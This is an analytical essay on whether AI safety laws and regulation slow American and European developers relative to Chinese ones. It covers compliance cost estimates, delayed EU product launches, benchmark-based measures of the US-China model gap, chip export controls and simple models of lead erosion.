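If the company took the whole $544 million out of its research computing budget, which Epoch AI put at about $5 billion, it would have 11% less to spend. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast implies that speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. Research would therefore run about 6% slower, losing three weeks a year. David Sacks described a lead of six to nine months. Even in this high case, a Chinese rival that spent nothing on safety would need nearly nine years to close a six-month lead.

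Most of the cost in the high case doesn't come from the law, either. Anthropic built its filters before any law required them, and a developer that sells to banks and hospitals would want some safeguards anyway. The example leaves out two possible effects of the law. Managers might hold back a product because they are unsure what a regulator will accept, and writing reports may take time from scarce engineers who would otherwise improve the model.

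The same compliance bill also takes a much larger share of a smaller company's spending. A developer that spends $500 million a year would lose 14% of that to a $70 million bill, but only 0.3% to a $1.7 million bill. This is a good argument for the revenue thresholds in the American laws. The EU's basic duties for general-purpose models have no such threshold.

### The €400,000 figure

Most published estimates of the AI Act's costs cover the other group of rules, those on high-risk uses. Sellers of software that grades exams or sorts job applications must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records, let people oversee it and run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for building and checking the product.

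The figures that Brookings repeated in 2024 come from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft act. It forecast that the act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It also estimated that compliance would cost a small business with one high-risk product up to €400,000, or about 40% of profits for a business with a turnover of €10 million.

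Mueller based the €31 billion estimate on a study that researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had done for the European Commission. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the study's figure of 17% extra cost applied only to high-risk systems, which it assumed were 10% of the total, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all AI spending. Applying it to only 10% of that spending reduces the estimate to about €3 billion over five years, and less if companies already test their products.

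CEPS estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. It had also never given a figure of €400,000, and suspected that Mueller had added €330,000 and €71,400 together. A company pays the setup cost once and can use the system for its next product.

Mueller had a reasonable answer on that point. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the quality system out of the official impact assessment because most companies making AI systems already had one. A medical device maker may well have one, but a five-person start-up is less likely to, and several hundred thousand euros is a real obstacle for a company that size. Mueller also conceded that the debate depended on what share of AI systems would count as high-risk.

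All these estimates date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models. They don't apply to frontier developers, and €400,000 is not the cost of the AI Act for every company.

Nobody can yet check the forecasts against experience, because the high-risk rules have not taken effect. They were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the final terms, which became law in July. The rules will apply to uses such as hiring and education from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover get simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines. The same amendments banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent and gave the Commission's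 AI Office more enforcement power. Tech Jacks Solutions noted that the duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

### Products that reached Europe late

Several AI products have arrived in Europe months after their launch elsewhere, or not at all.

| Product | What happened | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | The data protection authority had it blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Data protection |
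| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most of the world, while the Irish regulator asked for more information | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta shelved its European launch in June 2024, when the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts, and launched in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's image-reading Llama models | Meta withheld them from EU users from 2024 | Mainly data protection, according to Meta |
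| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU about five months after the United States | Competition law, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Reached the EU and Britain in February 2025, nearly three months late | OpenAI named no particular law |

The AI Act didn't directly cause any of these delays, since they had all started before its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Anticipation of the Act might have played some part, because companies do react to laws before they apply. Investment in European consumer ventures, for example, dropped between the GDPR's passage and its start date. But Britain also waited for Sora, and the AI Act doesn't apply there. Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, so data protection is the likelier reason.

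How regulators apply a law seems to matter as much as its text. Britain and the EU had nearly the same privacy rules, but Meta's assistant reached Britain in October 2024 and the EU five months later. British officials had settled their questions about training AI on users' posts by September 2024, while Meta did not resume its training plans in the EU until the following spring.

Apple's case is more contested. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, requires Apple to let rivals' products work with the iPhone as its own do. Apple said that opening up its new features in this way could endanger users' privacy. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's decision to hold the features back as an admission that it wanted to keep competitors out. Apple had an interest in making the law look burdensome, and the Commission had the opposite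 interest, so neither explanation is strong evidence alone. Apple launched the features five months later with the law still in force, which suggests that it could overcome the obstacle.

These delays mainly hurt Europeans who wanted the products. The American developers lost a few months of European sales but continued their research as before, and any European company selling a rival assistant had a little time without its largest competitors. The delays are good evidence that the rules imposed operational costs and slowed European users' access to new tools, but they hardly show that the rules made European AI developers less competitive.

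### Whether rules explain Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe has no company as large as Google or OpenAI because its market is split by language and national law, venture capital is scarce, bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail, and immigration policies attract too few skilled engineers. She rejects the common view that digital regulation is the reason.

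The timing strongly supports her argument. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets well before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so the law can't have caused a gap that already existed. The GDPR also covers American companies in Europe, so it can't easily explain why they do so well there.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and argues that regulation often speeds up innovation. He cites research on environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. He also claims that investment flows toward regulated markets, but the studies of venture capital after the GDPR found the opposite. He is more convincing when he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty. This fits Frey and Presidente's finding that technology companies patented more in fields related to the GDPR because they had to invent ways to comply. It is unclear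 whether those inventions were worth as much as the apps that disappeared.

Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, gave the best reply to Bradford in his September 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness. He agreed with much of her list, including the shortage of capital and the divided market. But he also counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. On this view, regulation is partly responsible for the divided market, because national authorities apply the same law differently. A start-up in Lisbon that wants customers in Berlin and Warsaw may have to satisfy several authorities before it earns anything. Bradford's timing argument is also weaker for the years since 2018, because even if rules didn't open the gap, they could have made it harder to close.

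In a speech a year later, Draghi said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones, and he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. The 20% figure is close to Demirer's estimate, but it makes the law look much more damaging when quoted without the 0.1% to 0.6% rise in total costs.

The Commission then granted most of the pause. It said that officials had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and that some countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. According to its proposal on IPEX, a website shared by European parliaments, these delays risked raising costs and slowing innovation. Supporters of the handicap claim can cite this as an admission from one of the institutions keenest on digital rules, but the reasons it gave concerned delays in preparing to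 apply them. The Dutch intelligence services had the same problem in 2018, when a law took effect before anyone had worked out how to apply it.

The expected savings from simplifying EU digital rules are modest. The Commission put the benefit of simpler AI Act documentation at €225 million or more a year, according to Eunews (2025). The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts total savings from a wider package of digital changes at up to €5 billion by 2029, about a quarter of what Demirer and colleagues estimate the GDPR costs in a single year. If paperwork were the main thing holding Europe back, savings of this size would do little to help. Draghi's side can answer that administrative savings don't account for start-ups that never found an investor. On that point, the 26% fall in deals is the most troubling figure for Bradford's argument, although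 the fall shrank after the first six months.

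## How far apart US, Chinese and European AI developers are, and why

Studies of the GDPR cover the effect of one law on companies in one market, but the handicap claim is about the gap between different countries' leading developers, which several groups now measure every few months. In early December 2026, the best Chinese models were about three months behind the best American ones on general tests and more than twice as far behind on some other measures.

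### Measuring the gap

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's servers. The leading Chinese developers publish most of their best models, while the leading American ones keep theirs closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched an open-weight model's combined score on many tests. On 3 December the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

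The lag changes from week to week. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, or 52 days if the count stops on 23 October, when Moonshot first sold access. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model scored 55 on another index that day, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 seventeen days later and the gap reopened. The average lag is steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists it as about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 on its general index.

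The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models and found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

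The estimated gap can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found the model about as good as American models two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on tests the centre had fixed in advance, some of them never published. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows a similar split, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model towards public questions or train on them by accident.

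Percentage differences in test scores are a worse measure of the gap than months, because they shrink when a test becomes easy for everybody. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 100% to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 97% on a mathematics test, but 78% to 44% on an unpublished programming test. Over all its tests, CAISI's scale implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high, so it would solve a task more than nine times in ten if DeepSeek's model had an even chance.

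None of these methods covers unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and if the American ones hold their models back for longer, the true gap is wider. People who follow the race closely tend to give larger figures. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put the gap at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang, a writer on China, gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution. Three months is therefore close to the lowest serious estimate, and the most favourable one for the claim that legal and oversight constraints handicap democracies, since a short lead is easier to lose.

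### Where Europe stands

None of the leading models named in these estimates is European. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything, including the training data. The project is an achievement in openness, but it is not an attempt to compete with the leading models.

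Europe has little of the hardware needed to develop AI. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Europe shares the remaining 18% with the rest of the world, including Japan, India and the Gulf states. Export controls don't explain this, since most of Europe could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Money explains more of it. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, while revenue at the American developer Anthropic was running at more than $65 billion a year in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the equivalent of Mistral's funding round in less than two weeks.

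Google DeepMind shows that people can do frontier AI research under European-style privacy rules if somebody pays for the computers. It is based in London, where its researchers work under a privacy law almost identical to the GDPR, and its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026. DeepMind's London staff have Google's money and computers, which Mistral's staff do not. This complicates the argument that strict rules handicap Europe, which has the strictest rules and is the furthest behind. The comparison is imperfect, because many of the people who build Gemini work in California and Britain is outside the AI Act.

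### Chips

Computing power is the largest measured difference between the United States and China. Developers need it to train bigger models and to run more experiments at once. Since October 2022, American export controls have barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese factories can't make up the shortfall. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) finds that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite data that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip bans and had never been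 money.

Yet the measured gap between US and Chinese models did not steadily widen after 2022. One reason is that chips still reached China despite the controls. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. Chinese developers also had stockpiles from before the controls, and they rented American chips in data centres outside China. A US rule of November 2026 closed much of the rental route.

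*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how much the next decisions on chips could matter. Its figures express the American stock of computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent from American cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
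| Strict enforcement against smuggling, renting and sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Without strict enforcement, the 2027 figure in the bottom row would be 6 instead of 12. Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If so, going from 6 to 12 would make American research about 40% faster relative to Chinese research. A rule that slowed American developers by 10% would undo about a third of that gain.

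These are forecasts, as is any figure for the effect of tighter controls on Chinese models. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may reach nine months. If that is right, the gap should grow visibly during 2027.

Changes in safety law have had no such visible effect so far. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If it had slowed American developers, the gap should have narrowed, but Epoch AI's average gap grew from three months to four after the law took effect. This is weak evidence, because the law's requirements are light, the two averages cover different periods, and AISI's cybersecurity gap narrowed at about the same time. The data are also too coarse to show an effect of a few days.

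### Money, people and copying

Chinese developers earn much less than their American rivals. Z.ai, which made the best open-weight cybersecurity model, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Anthropic's annualized revenue in 2026 was about 600 times that. The figures are from different years, and Chinese developers also rely on investors' money, but revenue on Anthropic's scale pays for chips and salaries. Wang argues that it also attracts talent, including many researchers from China, who come to American laboratories for the pay, the computing power and the chance to work with other good researchers.

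China's developers do surprisingly well with so little money and hardware. Parrack's figures imply that a leading American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, so the lag should grow by nearly six months every year. It has not, so something else is closing the gap about as fast as computing power widens it. Published research and people who change jobs must account for part of this. Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one, may account for another part.

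In 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training on their answers. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's cybersecurity results fit the accusation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model did significantly worse than the newest frontier models. A developer that distills a model can copy only the answers it gives ordinary customers, and American companies restrict help with hacking. That would explain why Chinese developers lag less on general tests than on cybersecurity, although a developer that simply gave hacking skills less priority would show the same pattern.

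### The rules Chinese developers work under

Since August 2023, China has required providers to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws require such prior approval for a general-purpose model. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

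A 2024 technical standard describes the tests. The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination. On samples of these, the model must give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time, refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Staff must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, which takes about 67 hours at a minute per item, and 96% of the items must pass. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and a hidden one in the file.

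Waiting for approval is a bigger burden on Chinese developers than the testing itself. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, when regulators granted the first approvals. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total burden.

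China's rules exempt internal research, so Moonshot can train its next model while it waits for permission to launch the current one. Like the American companies whose products reached Europe late, it loses customers for a few months but little research time. Political censorship of training data may do more lasting harm, but no one has measured it.

Chinese developers carry a lighter burden in guarding against dangerous capabilities. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the safety group SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI's testers also found that safeguards hardly got in their way. Anthropic's filters against weapons requests have increased the computing it uses to answer users by between 1% and 24%, and a Chinese developer without such filters avoids that increase. The Chinese state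 has also helped developers in some fields, for example by giving police data to facial recognition companies.

Beijing has imposed much heavier costs when it acted without notice. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale, worth more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2021 and the taxi-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion in 2022. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value during this regulatory campaign. It ended shortly before ChatGPT appeared, when those companies were the obvious funders of a Chinese competitor. It is unclear how much the campaign delayed Chinese AI, because strict Covid lockdowns and a property slump hurt the economy in the same years, and Alibaba later became a leading publisher of open-weight models. Independent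 courts might have blocked or softened some of these measures, so the lack of limits on the state was itself a burden on developers. Beijing has since added another burden by pressing companies to do without American chips, which Rhodium Group describes as a bet on self-reliance.

### What a slowdown would do to a three-month lead

If American developers have a three-month lead and a new rule slows them by a share *s*, they make 12 × (1 − *s*) months of normal progress in a year. If Chinese developers keep moving at the pace the Americans had before the rule, they make 12 months of progress, and the lead shrinks by 12*s* months.

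| Slowdown | Lead lost in a year | Lead left after a year | Time until the whole lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 months (about 4 days) | 2.9 months | 25 years |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 2.4 months | 5 years |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 1.8 months | 2½ years |

A 10% slowdown would matter because it would use up 40% of the lead in the first year. But even the high estimate of a frontier developer's safety budget implied a much smaller slowdown, of 6%.

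The Dutch intelligence services lost 9% and 10% of their staff capacity to a new law. A similar loss at an AI company would slow its research by less than 10%, because its computers would keep running as before. Suppose that research speed is proportional to staff raised to the power *a*, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 0.5, which is about what Parrack's figures imply. If *a* is also 0.5, a 10% cut in staff slows research by 5%, and the company loses 0.6 months of lead a year. If *a* is 0.2, because people mostly wait for experiments to finish, research slows by 2% and the company loses about a week of lead a year. The loss would be larger if the rule occupied the few engineers who run the biggest training jobs.

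If a law made developers wait 30 days before using each new model in their own research, and they built two a year, they would lose at most two months of lead a year. The actual loss would be smaller, because they would keep working with the older model. None of the American state laws or the EU's rules for general-purpose models imposes such a wait.

The calculation also changes if the follower learns from the leader. On Parrack's figures, a Chinese laboratory on its own would make about 0.53 months of progress for every American month. If it makes up the rest by learning from American work, and learns more the further behind it is, the lead settles at the length where this learning offsets the Americans' faster progress, here three months. If the Americans slow down by a share *s*, they also leave less to copy, so the lead settles at a new length, shorter by the fraction *s*/(1 − 0.53).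 A 10% slowdown would shorten the lead by 21%, or about 0.6 months. The lead would lose roughly half a month in the first year and almost nothing after the second.

This result depends heavily on the 0.53 figure. If Chinese developers could manage 0.8 on their own, the same 10% slowdown would eventually remove half the lead, and at 0.9 it would remove all of it. But if American companies halved the rate at which rivals learn from them, the lead would settle at six months. Guarding models and their outputs could therefore lengthen the lead by more than the 10% slowdown would shorten it.

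### How little safety rules might matter, and the objections

The blogger Scott Alexander also estimated, in late 2025, that safety rules would reduce the American lead only slightly. His Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the budgets of two nonprofit groups that test models for dangerous abilities, about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a company to do the same. It assumes that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would cost about a thousandth as much as the training. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would raise the figure to about 1%, and he added another 1% for future rules. Together these would reduce an American advantage of 10 to 1 in computing power to 9.8 to 1.

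The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about GPT-6. If the training run cost $2.5 billion, the tests would be 1% of it, and the same allowance for delay would bring the total to 10%. Alexander thought the hardware advantage was worth one to two years, but the lead measured in 2026 is much shorter. Even so, a 10% loss of computing power slows research by about 5%, so the lead would shrink by about 0.6 months a year. He also argued that safety rules could help America in the race, for instance by making companies protect their models from Chinese spies, or by preventing an accident that would bring much harsher laws.

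Alexander did worry about rules on the businesses that use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions. He thinks China expects its models to trail and hopes to win by using slightly older ones in factories, drones and schools. Low prices help that strategy. One long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with an American model and about $1.19 with DeepSeek's. If adoption decides the race, a three-month lead in test scores is the wrong thing to protect, and laws that make hospitals and small companies afraid to use AI could do more damage than any legal duty on Anthropic or OpenAI.

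Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts much of Alexander's argument, but a related discussion there raises the concern that good researchers may leave a company that gives them a lot of compliance work, a loss that budgets don't capture. Someone replied that compliance for frontier models is mostly designing tests, which researchers are generally happy to do. That seems right for the present laws, but would be less so if they came to require more reports than experiments.

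Chris Brose of Anduril raised the most serious objection, that a small lead might decide everything because better AI builds better AI. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage or have only gradual effects. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of today's progress, and a rule that caused a one-month delay would lose ten months of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes the opposite point about ordinary technologies. Edison may have won the race to electricity, but the balance of power hardly changed and every developed country now has it. The essay applies this to AI only if AI is a normal technology, so it doesn't answer people who think it isn't.

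Even with very fast progress, a three-month lead decides the contest only if the leader can use it to do something the follower can't undo. Nobody knows whether that is possible, so a cautious government could reasonably want a longer lead than the usual calculations would justify. The same reasoning makes chips and secrecy more valuable, and by the estimates above, both affect the lead much more than current safety laws do.

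An American lead in computing power is also less decisive if China pools its computers and the United States does not, a possibility Parrack (2026) raises in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* If five American companies split a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project, and its research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Competition law could hinder American companies from pooling their computers, and may be the legal constraint that matters most to the race at the frontier.
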